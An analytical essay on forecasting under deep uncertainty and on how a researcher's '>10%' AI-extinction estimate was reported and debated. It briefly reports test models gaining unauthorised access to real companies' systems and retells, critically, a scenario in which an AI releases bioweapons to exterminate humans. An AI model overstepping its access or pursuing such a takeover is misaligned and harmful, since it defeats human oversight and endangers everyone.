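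John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction. In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), he explained that roulette wasn't uncertain in his sense, and that even the weather was only moderately uncertain. His examples of real uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years, when a new invention would become obsolete, and the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. "We simply do not know," he wrote, because there was no scientific basis for calculating a probability. But he added that people still have to act, so they behave as if they had calculated one.

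Keynes was right that his readers could not have calculated the probability of a European war from a table of past wars. But in February 1937 they knew that Germany was rearming and had sent troops into the Rhineland, so they could reasonably think a war more probable than it had seemed ten years earlier. They could also see that a war by 1957 was at least as probable as a war by 1947, because the longer period includes the shorter one. Similarly, someone with no idea what copper would cost in 1957 could be almost sure that people would still be buying it. Keynes's argument is a reason to avoid exact figures, and perhaps to use ranges, but it doesn't rule out believing some things more strongly than others.

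### Things that don't exist yet

Unlike Knight's manufacturer, who knew what a factory was, innovators may not know what kinds of things they will be dealing with. Decision researchers now speak of *deep uncertainty* when, as some hold, nobody can give probabilities or even list the possible outcomes. *Ontological uncertainty and innovation*, by Lane and Maxfield, is about the difficulty of listing the outcomes. They distinguish uncertainty about whether a statement is true, uncertainty about what it means, and *ontological uncertainty*, which is about what kinds of entities the world contains.

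Their main example is LonWorks, a technology for connecting small computers inside everyday objects. Lane and Maxfield, in *Building a New Market System*, trace it to the early 1980s, when Mike Markkula, a co-founder of Apple, asked himself what would happen when a computer cost a dollar and weighed a few grams. He thought that most things could then contain one and work together, so that an alarm clock might start a coffee pot. In 1988 he and his associates drafted a business plan for a company, Echelon, to sell the technology. They predicted very rapid and widespread adoption in markets ranging from houses and vehicles to agriculture and medicine.

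LonWorks went on sale in December 1990, and by the end of its first decade companies had used it in more than 5,000 products. Echelon's growth was steady but not spectacular, and some of it came from odd places. One of the earliest uses was measuring and billing drinks in Las Vegas casino hotels. For several years Echelon's largest-volume customer made vacuum pumps for chip factories, and Echelon later became a specialist in electricity meters. Part of the difficulty was that a manufacturer had little reason to build in LonWorks unless it believed that many others would do the same. Lane and Maxfield judge that nobody could have foreseen the consequences of Echelon's choices.

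No list of outcomes drawn up in 1988 would have included all this. Still, Markkula's broad idea was right. Cheap computers ended up inside ordinary objects, and many of them exchange messages. He could have been confident of that without thinking of casinos. But the prediction of rapid adoption was also broad, and it was wrong, so leaving out the details doesn't guarantee that a forecast will be right.

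A forecaster who suspects that her list of possibilities is incomplete can set aside some credence for "something I haven't thought of". But she can't say how probable a new piece of evidence would be if that vague possibility were true, so she has no likelihood ratio to use in Bayes' theorem. Some questions avoid much of this problem. "Will a tenth of humanity die within five years?" has only two answers, and they cover every possible cause, including causes that don't exist yet. She can have a credence in each answer without a complete list of causes, though she may have little evidence to base it on.

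In *Foresight, Complexity, and Strategy*, Lane and Maxfield (1995) advise firms that can't see far ahead to revise their forecasts often rather than give up on planning. They recommend that firms keep reinterpreting who else is in their world and what those others are doing, and build relationships that may produce something nobody expected.

### Predicting what nobody has discovered

Karl Popper claimed to have a logical proof that people can't predict the course of history. He outlined it in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes at length. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, but that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, someone who had known in 1957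 exactly how the internet would work would already have made the discovery. Popper therefore concluded that nobody can predict history by such methods.

Popper doesn't commit form B here, because he gives a reason why people must be ignorant rather than arguing from the fact that they are. His argument also doesn't show that the future is undetermined. Even if every thought were determined by prior causes, a thinker might be unable to work out her next idea before having it.

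The weakness is the argument's scope, because predicting what a discovery will be is different from predicting that somebody will make it. A teacher can be confident that half the class will solve a problem by Friday even if she hasn't solved it herself. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. He turned out to be roughly right, though he couldn't have described all the inventions this would take. Popper himself accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under given conditions, and said that he had ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them.

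The physicist David Deutsch built on Popper's argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He used "prediction" for conclusions that follow from good explanations and "prophecy" for claims to know what nobody can know yet. In his view, prophecy tends towards pessimism because people can often see a problem coming before anybody has thought of the solution. Thomas Malthus, for example, expected population to outrun the food supply but didn't foresee how much more food farmers would learn to grow.

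Critics of AI forecasts also use this argument, saying that an AI able to create new explanations would require ideas nobody has had yet, so extrapolating a trend to predict when it will arrive is prophecy. This is a fair objection to a forecaster who claims to know the date. It also helps explain why professional forecasters in 2021 so badly underestimated the next year's AI mathematics scores, since they couldn't know which new methods would raise them. But forecasters who gave some probability to a very high score did better than those who ruled it out. The unpredictability of new ideas is therefore a reason to spread probability over a wider range of outcomes, rather than to refuse to assign probabilities.

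Deutsch's point about pessimism is harder to apply to AI than to food. Both the dangers and any solutions may come from knowledge that doesn't exist yet. And a person who trusts that somebody will find the solutions in time is predicting the growth of knowledge, which Popper said nobody could do.

### When a forecast contains a decision

Human choice makes the future hard to predict for a different reason. Someone deciding whether to ban a technology hasn't made her decision yet, so she doesn't lack information about it in the way she lacks information about the weather. If she treats the decision as one more thing to forecast, she may overlook that it is up to her.

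Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, made a similar complaint about *AI 2027*, a detailed story published in 2025 about how AI might overtake humanity within a few years. In Reboot's interview *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she objected that the smooth narrative makes events seem inevitable and gives readers little idea of where they could intervene. By her account, the story's outcome, extinction or a flourishing future, depends on whether a committee votes six to four or four to six. She says one of the story's authors replied that they didn't want a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to have that much influence. They planned to publish recommendations later, and thought these would make more sense once readers could see where things were heading by default.

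"By default" makes the forecast conditional, and stating the condition plainly makes it more useful. According to an essay for the Mises Institute, Popper objected to prophecies of the form "A will happen" but approved of scientific predictions of the form "if you want A, do B", which people can test by doing B. A conditional forecast about policy has a similar form.

Suppose that Anna and Ben agree about AI. Each gives catastrophe a probability of 0.04 if governments adopt a strict policy and 0.20 if they adopt a lax one. They disagree about politics. Anna expects a strict policy with a probability of 0.8, and Ben with a probability of only 0.2. Their overall credences are

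Anna: (0.8 × 0.04) + (0.2 × 0.20) = 0.072

Ben: (0.2 × 0.04) + (0.8 × 0.20) = 0.168

Anna gives a p(doom) of 7 per cent and Ben gives 17. Ben is more pessimistic about governments, but a listener would think he is far more worried about the technology. A third person, Carla, thinks that policy makes no difference.

| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe under strict policy | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
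| Probability of catastrophe under lax policy | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Probability of strict policy | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Announced p(doom) | 7% | 17% | 10% |

Anna and Ben agree about AI, and Carla disagrees with them, even though her 10 per cent falls between their estimates. Anna and Ben both think that a strict policy would lower the risk by 16 percentage points, so they have the same reason to support it. If it becomes law, both will say 4 per cent, without having learned anything new about AI. A minister choosing the policy should ignore the 7 and the 17 and compare the 4 per cent risk under a strict policy with the 20 per cent risk without one.

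All this assumes that the adoption of a policy isn't evidence of how dangerous AI is, but it might be. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that AI is hard to control. A strict policy would halve the risk of catastrophe in either case, from 40 to 20 per cent if AI is hard to control and from 4 to 2 per cent if it is easy. But governments will probably act only after serious accidents, so she expects a strict policy with a probability of 0.9 if AI is hard to control and 0.1 if it is easy. Her credence in catastrophe should then be about 18 per cent if she learns only that governments have adopted the strict policy, and about 8 per cent if she learns only that they have kept the lax one.

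Anyone who read those two figures as the effects of the policies would conclude that strictness more than doubles the danger, when in fact it halves the danger. Jaynes's warning about mistaking conditional probabilities for physical influences applies to politics as well. A forecaster who wants to help the minister should ask what would happen if she changed only the policy. Even then, we can check only the forecast for the policy she chooses.

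### Claims of inevitability

People also make the opposite mistake and treat the future as already settled. Like "it is uncertain", "it is inevitable" doesn't mention a person, but the speaker may mean only that she can't imagine how anyone would prevent the outcome. If she treats the limits of her imagination as a feature of history, she commits form A of the fallacy.

In 2025 Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, published an essay titled "The future of AI is already written". *Human agency at stake* attributes two theses to it, that people discover technologies instead of shaping them and that humanity doesn't control its technological path. Some evidence supports the first, since inventors working independently have often arrived at the same thing within a few years of each other. But even if the order of inventions were fixed, people might still influence when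 each one arrives, who controls it and what safeguards come with it. A ten-year delay could determine whether people develop methods for controlling an AI before they build it.

Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, sums up Mechanize's message as "you can't beat them, so you might as well join them". He rejects total determinism and thinks people can speed up some technologies relative to others. Mechanize has an obvious commercial interest in its conclusion, which is a reason to check its argument but doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

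Believing that a future is inevitable isn't always comforting. *Water Above the Ocean* takes a determinist view of technology and presents it as alarming, because governments that no longer need their citizens' labour may not treat them well. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* argues that determinist claims are neither positive nor negative in themselves, and warns that they make people entrenched and distrustful.

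Even if prior causes settle everything that happens, people's decisions are among those causes. Ancient philosophers discussed a puzzle about a sick man who reasons that if he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor. The Stoic Chrysippus, who believed in fate, replied that the man may be fated to recover *by* calling a doctor. Similarly, someone can believe that the future of AI is already determined and still think that a treaty will help determine it.

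Cowen's essay drew on both uncertainty and inevitability. The Free Press, an online newspaper, republished it as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, with an introduction that described it as arguing that nobody can or will stop the technology. It is consistent to believe that AI is unstoppable and that nobody knows where it will lead. But "unstoppable" is a forecast about what governments and companies will do for years to come, and it deserves as much suspicion as a forecast of catastrophe.

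### Acting on one's own uncertainty

The mathematician Timothy Gowers responded to his ignorance differently. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) explains why he joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which fellow mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had just set up. Gowers says he isn't an expert and was less concerned than Tsimerman. He joined because he didn't really know how worried he ought to be, and because the stakes were so high that he wanted as many people as possible to think about the question.

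This statement is about Gowers himself, and he uses it to decide what to do, not to claim that AI's future is unknowable. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That figure is right if he means 0.1 percentage points, since a thousandth of the world's population is about eight million people. If the risk were 10 per cent and mathematicians removed a thousandth of that risk, the figure would be about 800,000. Either way, the calculation assumes, but doesn't show, that mathematicians can have such an effect.

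Gowers also tried to become less ignorant. He had avoided the subject, partly because he feared it would bring moral responsibilities he didn't want. He came to think that his old objections were the ones people think of first, and that those who had studied the question already had answers to them. So he began to read, and finished a book by two of the most pessimistic writers on AI within a day. Reading was a sensible use of his time because his credence had low resilience.

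His reasoning supports steps that require little sacrifice, such as reading and advising. Tsimerman thinks an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more for safety than mathematics, especially in the short term. A treaty would also require far more sacrifice, and someone deciding whether to support one would need a firmer view of the danger than Gowers says he has.

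## What a published probability of AI catastrophe tells the public

Most people who want a firmer view of the danger from AI have to rely on someone who knows more about it than they do. In September 2026, many of them heard a figure of 10 per cent from a man whose job is to make AI safe. He presented it as his own belief, but much of the argument that followed was about what kind of claim it was.

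### How the estimate changed as people repeated it

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. *Will AI kill us all?* (Doyle, 2026) quotes his claim that AI's developers think it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

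Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that he and his colleagues sincerely thought AI could wipe out humanity. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

Hubinger had presented the estimate as his own, given a lower limit instead of an exact figure, and set a period that runs until September 2036. Coverage soon dropped or altered all three details. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, left out "personally" and the decade. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, changed "more than 10%" to 10%. Her summary also added "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger hadn't attached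 to his figure, which made his estimate look conditional.

The deadline in Hubinger's estimate changed most as others repeated it. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) changed "within the next decade" to "within the decade". The blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) quoted Hubinger correctly but said "this decade" in its summary. Chen's *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026) attributed Hubinger's number to Coxon and moved the deadline to 2030, although the article reports the two men's statements separately. Shendruk's essay, which attacks the number, quoted the right words and then restated them as "by 2030". The writers probably merged Hubinger's ten years with Coxon's "end of the decade".

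The mistake makes a large difference. If the danger were spread evenly over time, a 10 per cent probability over ten years would mean about 4 per cent by the end of 2030, while 10 per cent by the end of 2030 would mean about 22 per cent over the ten years. Maxwell reports that Hubinger thinks the current risks are low, so Hubinger's figure for 2030 might be lower than an even spread suggests.

Hubinger said that AI could kill everyone, and then gave a 10 per cent probability that it would. People merged the two statements into a "10% chance that AI could kill all humans", which literally means a 10 per cent chance that AI will be capable of it. On that reading, if a capable AI had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, the probability of extinction would be only 5 per cent.

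Some articles presented the probability as a fact about the world rather than as someone's belief. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), a wry column about pensions, stated below its headline that the odds on humans still existing by 2030 "are almost 90 per cent". In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) wrote that researchers had "publicly acknowledged" a non-zero chance of extinction. The word "acknowledged" suggests that the chance was already a fact and that the researchers had finally admitted it, though Scribner then explains that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

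### The case against giving a number

Shendruk objects that nobody measured or calculated anything to arrive at the figure, which she calls "a hunch with a percent sign". Forecasters base the chance of rain on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash come from a century of safety data. A p(doom) has only the speaker's reputation behind it, so the public has to trust the person without a method to check. She doesn't think averaging many experts' numbers helps, since the average would be baseless too. She also worries that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing, such as when criminals used deepfakes of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman.

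She is partly right about averaging. It cancels errors that differ between experts, but not errors they share. Her remark that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong is weaker. Nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so any record we can consult will contain only failures.

The software engineer Jake Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that when an "alignment science lead" says 10 per cent, most people assume the number is an expert estimate based on evidence. In the debates over COVID, epidemiologists could study populations, earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms, but no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Gold accepts that private credences are useful for comparing and revising beliefs, and he thinks it is reasonable to warn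 people about AI, as long as the warnings don't include numbers.

Gold also points out that Hubinger graduated only in 2019. This matters less than he suggests, because even with another twenty years in computing, Hubinger would have had no past cases of AI causing extinction to learn from. But Gold is right that the question requires knowledge beyond alignment. Whether AI could kill everyone also depends on biology, infrastructure and how governments respond in an emergency, and an alignment researcher may know no more about these than other educated people.

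The economist Tim Harford thinks the first difficulty is knowing what a sensible estimate would look like. In Harford (2026), *The problem with P(doom)*, he recalls Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts, which is to define the outcome, set a deadline and wait, but waiting is no use if the outcome is everyone's death. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, told the BBC that 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

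Harford also questions the purpose of such forecasts. People make them to start conversations, attract attention or build a reputation, and even an accurate forecast may not help anyone make a decision. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want it in mainframes, laptops or games consoles. Similarly, a minister who learned that the probability of catastrophe was exactly 10 per cent still wouldn't know whether to guard biology laboratories or restrict the training of new models.

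### Past cases, theory and track records

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) made the fullest version of the case against these numbers before the dispute began, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments acting on forecasts of the risk, though not to forecasting it as an academic exercise. If they announced an 80 per cent probability that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence before acting. A government that restricts the open release of AI models burdens people who may reject the forecast, so it owes them a justification they can examine. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three possible grounds for such a justification: past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's record of good forecasts.

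An insurer estimates the probability that a driver will crash from the record of similar drivers, who are the *reference class*. The *reference class problem* is that every case belongs to many classes, and the frequencies differ. Suppose that each year 4 per cent of all drivers in a city crash, 9 per cent of those under 25, and 2 per cent of those with small electric cars. A 22-year-old with a small electric car belongs to all three groups. The insurer can narrow the class to young people with such cars, but every time she narrows it she has fewer cases to count, and a class that contains only this driver has almost no record. The percentages are facts about groups, and to apply one to a particular driver she has to judge which similarities matter. Anyone who forgets this will mistake her judgement for a property of the driver.

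Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the choice of data matters more for some forecasts than for others. For car insurance, it might change the estimate by about 20 per cent, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing data is harder for political events. Tetlock suggested that someone forecasting whether Greece would leave the euro could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For extinction by AI, people have proposed looking at the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps with the main questions, which are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

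One way round the problem is to study smaller disasters, because forecasts of them can be checked and may reveal something about larger ones. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast harms that range from a thousand deaths to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. The systems put the probability that AI will kill around a billion people at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. But the blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, doubts that counting deaths from AI would work, because there have been too few for a reliable trend, and a trend would describe today's AI rather than the later systems people are worried about.

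A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts his probability of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds. He can be precise because he has worked out that the man is looking for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and only the choice of bust is left to chance. Asteroid impacts are a real example. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can estimate how often a very large one occurs. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide.

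No theory comparable to the one behind the asteroid calculation exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing human-level AI will need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't address loss of control at all. Growiec and Prettner's formula for p(doom) isn't a comparable theory either, because somebody has to supply a credence for each of its four steps.

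A forecaster who can't explain her estimate may still deserve trust if she has usually been right. But without past cases or a theory to work from, forecasters disagree widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts gave extinction by AI this century a probability of at least 12 per cent, while half the superforecasters gave it 0.38 per cent or less. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that past success could show whom to believe. A good record of forecasting elections wouldn't make someone's prediction of an alien landing credible.

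Narayanan and Kapoor also argue mathematically that people can't tell from a forecaster's record whether he exaggerates small risks. In their example, forecaster F always gives the true probability, meaning how often events of that kind happen. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, so he gives 1 per cent even to a one-in-a-million event. F and G answer different sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million questions before F had a 95 per cent probability of outscoring G on the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. On the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

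These totals are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions, and luck in the questions outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is above 1 per cent, and somewhat more than 100,000 questions are enough on the logarithmic score. If all the questions are about events with probabilities below 1 per cent, one or two thousand are enough. So a habit of exaggerating small risks can be detected with enough questions about rare events. But Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the alien landing still applies, because skill at forecasting rare floods or bankruptcies may not carry over to forecasting extinction by AI.

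They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and among people who work on AI safety a high p(doom) can signal commitment. They think scoring rules also push unsure forecasters towards the top of their range, though this need not be a bias. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or one in a million should estimate it at about 0.5 per cent, the average of the two.

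Narayanan and Kapoor don't examine why estimates might be too low. They hold that the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That may be a good rule for governments, but readers can't use it to decide what to believe, because the size of a risk doesn't depend on who has to prove it. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and one reader asked in the comments how they could be confident of that if forecasts are so unreliable. We can know that something raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is, as with driving without a seat belt, but this too requires evidence.

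Some of the evidence they found lacking in 2024 now exists. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had gained access to real companies' computer systems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Samuel Marks, another researcher at Anthropic, cited these incidents in support of Coxon. Such incidents are more probable if AI is hard to control than if it is easy, so they should raise people's credence that it is hard. But they don't show how often a loss of control would end in extinction, so no one can derive a figure like 10 per cent from them.

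### Alexander's defence of such probabilities

Scott Alexander had already defended such numbers against the broader objection that probabilities make sense only for repeatable events, such as drawing balls from an urn. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), he imagines experts who study whether people could land on Mars by 2050. They find serious faults in all the planned rockets and conclude that a landing is very unlikely. Nobody would object to this conclusion, even though the experts have no mathematical model. But reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 is also very unlikely, and the three are clearly not equally unlikely. A space agency might act differently on a probability of 5 per cent than on one of 25 per cent. Alexander thinks giving the number is clearer than making listeners guess what "unlikely" means.

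Alexander denies that a probability has to convey how much the speaker knows. He would give 50 per cent both to heads on a fair coin and to heads on one biased in an unknown direction. People accept this in ordinary speech. Alexander says no when asked whether vaccines cause autism, because of dozens of excellent studies. He also says no when asked whether drinking monkey blood causes autism, but only because nobody has ever suggested it and it would be odd. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind an answer can ask. They can also ask about resilience, which a single probability doesn't show.

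Alexander also disagrees that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. He says that citing the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe is like saying that climatologists believe in global warming. The listener learns that a knowledgeable person found some arguments convincing, and can go and read them.

Alexander's strongest example is Samotsvety, a group of highly successful forecasters. Suppose they give a 17 per cent probability that a president will be impeached. Events to which they give 17 per cent happen about 17 per cent of the time, and an oil trader who used their numbers would do better than one who used random numbers. Alexander concludes that 17 has special properties that other numbers lack, and is best called "the chance of the thing happening". If anyone objects to calling it a probability, he offers to call it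 a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

The forecasters' success shows that probabilities for unique events can be useful, but not that each event has a single correct probability. Suppose it rains in a town on 30 per cent of days. A forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, meaning that her probabilities match the frequencies. A better-informed colleague who says 90 per cent on a quarter of the days and 10 per cent on the rest can be perfectly calibrated too. On some mornings one says 30 per cent and the other says 90, and neither has made a mistake. Samotsvety's 17 per cent is special because skilled people used the public evidence well. Someone who knew how the senators planned to vote could give a very different number and be just as well calibrated. Alexander's phrase "the chance of the thing happening" makes it easy to mistake the forecasters'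 credence for a property of the event.

Forecasting extinction is also very different from forecasting an impeachment. Alexander gives a 20 per cent probability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100, but nobody has checked a long series of such forecasts to see whether a fifth of them come true. He agrees that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars, but argues that a probability is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him about the principle, but they disagree with him about whether these estimates are good enough to justify a policy.

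### What listeners assume

Alexander's advice to ask how much evidence there is works in a conversation, but somebody who reads "10%" in a headline can't question Hubinger. Valentine (2026) discusses this problem in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, which he wrote in November on LessWrong, a forum whose members often state their beliefs as percentages. He explains that among them, "I think there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone" means roughly that it seems unlikely but far from impossible. Other people, he says, hear an expert giving a probability in his own field and infer that he used some well-understood procedure, because most of the probabilities they meet come from such procedures, as in rain forecasts, the odds of surviving surgery, and polls.

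He imagines a financial adviser who tells you that your portfolio has a 0.05 per cent chance of going bust, and later admits that she guessed. You would be angry even if the figure sincerely reflected how likely she thought it was, because you relied on a calculation she had never done.

The client has made a reasonable mistake about how her adviser arrived at the number, but she hasn't committed the mind projection fallacy. Even a proper procedure would not have made the number a property of the portfolio. *Matters of Degree* (Recht, 2026) describes how weather forecasters run many simulations, count how many produce rain, and treat that frequency as a degree of belief about rain on Sunday. The result is still a credence, though it is based on a great deal of physics and checking.

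Even people who know that a figure is a credence may disagree about whether it is high. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor thought 15 per cent was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. They think experts are expressing vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

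### Two mistakes about the same figure

Someone who thinks Hubinger discovered how likely extinction is has mistaken his credence for a fact about the world, and will probably misread other people's estimates too. Scribner reports that Hinton put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put it at 10 to 25 per cent. Three people in the same field who have read the same arguments may agree because of what they read, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three matching thermometer readings. Hinton also calls such estimates gut feeling.

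Other readers reject the figure because nobody measured anything. They assume that a probability means something only if it measures the world. The credulous reader makes the same assumption but thinks the measurement took place. If Jaynes is right, both are wrong about what a probability is. The assumption would also rule out any forecast that humanity will be fine. Shendruk commits herself to a low credence when she calls extinction a "wild claim", and she has no measurement to support it either.

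But much of the criticism doesn't need this premise. One can accept that Hubinger's 10 per cent is a meaningful report of his belief and still ask why anyone else should share it. Gold grants that credences are useful, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept in principle that unique events can be given probabilities. Even the hosts of the podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on probability*, who are among Alexander's harsher critics, explain that they aren't defending frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies. The objection about reliability is separate and sound. Shendruk also makes it, alongside the weaker one, when she points out how widely the estimates vary.

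An unreliable estimate can still be informative, to a degree that depends on the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reader thinks an AI catastrophe has a 5 per cent chance of happening. She also thinks the head of alignment at an AI company would announce a figure above 10 per cent with probability 0.8 if a catastrophe is coming, and 0.6 if it isn't, because people who fear AI are more likely to take that job. If he does announce such a figure, the likelihood ratio is 4/3, and her credence should rise to about 6.6 per cent. Taking his figure for a measurement would raise her credence above 10 per cent, while dismissing it as meaningless would leave it at 5 per cent.

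Hubinger also said that Anthropic doesn't have a plan for aligning superintelligence. This statement included no percentage and fewer people repeated it, but it deserved more attention. Making such a plan is his job, so he is well placed to know whether one exists. His statement is also about the present, so colleagues could confirm or deny it.

### What a speaker could add

Valentine lists four alternatives to simply announcing a number, and admits that each has a drawback. A researcher can explain that there are no good models, that researchers disagree about basic assumptions, and that she would say 20 per cent if forced to give a number. This is accurate but rarely quoted in full. She can say "a small but serious chance", but this leaves out her estimate. She can quote the median from a survey, but that isn't her own view. Or she can say only that the risk is far too high, which conveys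 very little.

Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, declined to give a probability of AI catastrophe when he spoke in Toronto in November 2026. Henry (2026) reports in *Whatever the Odds* that Christiano told the audience that whether they thought the probability was 50, 5 or 90 per cent, a catastrophe was credible enough to prepare for. Henry agrees, and argues that research into how AI models work internally is worth doing at any of these odds, though how much to spend should depend on them. This approach is less helpful for measures with serious drawbacks, such as a pause in AI development. A pause that halved the risk would reduce it by 45 percentage points if it were 90 per cent but by only 2.5 if it were 5 per cent, so a government might accept the drawbacks in one case and not in the other.

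Speakers who give a number can say how they reached it. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to publish their process and the evidence they considered, so that policymakers can judge whether these are good enough. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but points out that policymakers can ask experts for more than a probability. Speakers could usefully add what they expect to see in the next year or two if they are right, because other people could check that.

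She should also say what she is assuming about people's behaviour. In another comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, a reader pointed out that if everyone expected engineers to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but someone would still need to prepare. An estimate for AI may likewise be low only because the speaker, like Anna in the earlier example, expects a strict policy.

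The way people misreported Hubinger's sentence suggests further precautions. He wrote "personally", but the word was easy to drop. A calendar year would have been harder to misread than "the next decade", and a range would have been more informative than a lower limit, which is consistent with both 11 and 90 per cent. A researcher might write: "My own guess, which I can't calculate from past cases or a tested theory, is a 10 to 20 per cent probability that AI kills everyone by 2036 if companies carry on as they are." An editor could still shorten this to "10% chance by 2030", but only by changing the date.

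## Imagined scenarios and claims that cannot yet be tested

People who want to make the danger of extinction from AI vivid often tell a story, because a probability doesn't describe how AI would kill anyone. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the scenario that Saffron Huang criticized, an AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread unnoticed and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors. Under the heading "Really? Really?", the psychologist Steven Pinker quotes the passage in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

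Nobody has observed anything like Consensus-1, and treating it as a fact about the future would be form A of the mind projection fallacy, which mistakes a product of the imagination for something real. But imagining it is not an error. Jaynes thought that scientists also have to invent causes, but that they treat their inventions as hypotheses to test, unlike the people who invented storm gods. By that standard, we should judge a scenario by how firmly people believe it and what would make them give it up, not by how strange it is.

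Pinker cites Scott Alexander's estimates of the risk of extinction to show that *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, is more than a thought experiment. But none of those estimates is above one in three, so Alexander hasn't mistaken the story for fact.

The date in the title is tentative too. Pinker, writing about six weeks before the start of 2027, notes that 2027 was the authors' "modal" year and that their median dates were somewhat later. A modal year is the most likely single year, but it may still be unlikely. Suppose someone gives an event a 20 per cent probability of happening in 2027 and 10 per cent in each of the next few years. Her modal year is 2027, but her median is 2030, when the cumulative probability reaches 50 per cent. The killing in the story happens in 2030, so 2027 must be the date of an earlier step.

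### Detailed stories and broad claims

A detailed story about the future is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 that AI will cause extinction. A story about how it happens adds six details, such as the year, the biological weapons and the drones, and she gives each a probability of one half if the earlier ones are right. Her credence in the whole story is 0.2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.3 per cent. She can agree with Pinker that it won't happen like that and keep her credence of 0.2 in extinction. For the same reason, a frightened reader shouldn't become more confident because the story is specific, since the details that make it easier to picture also make it less likely to come true.

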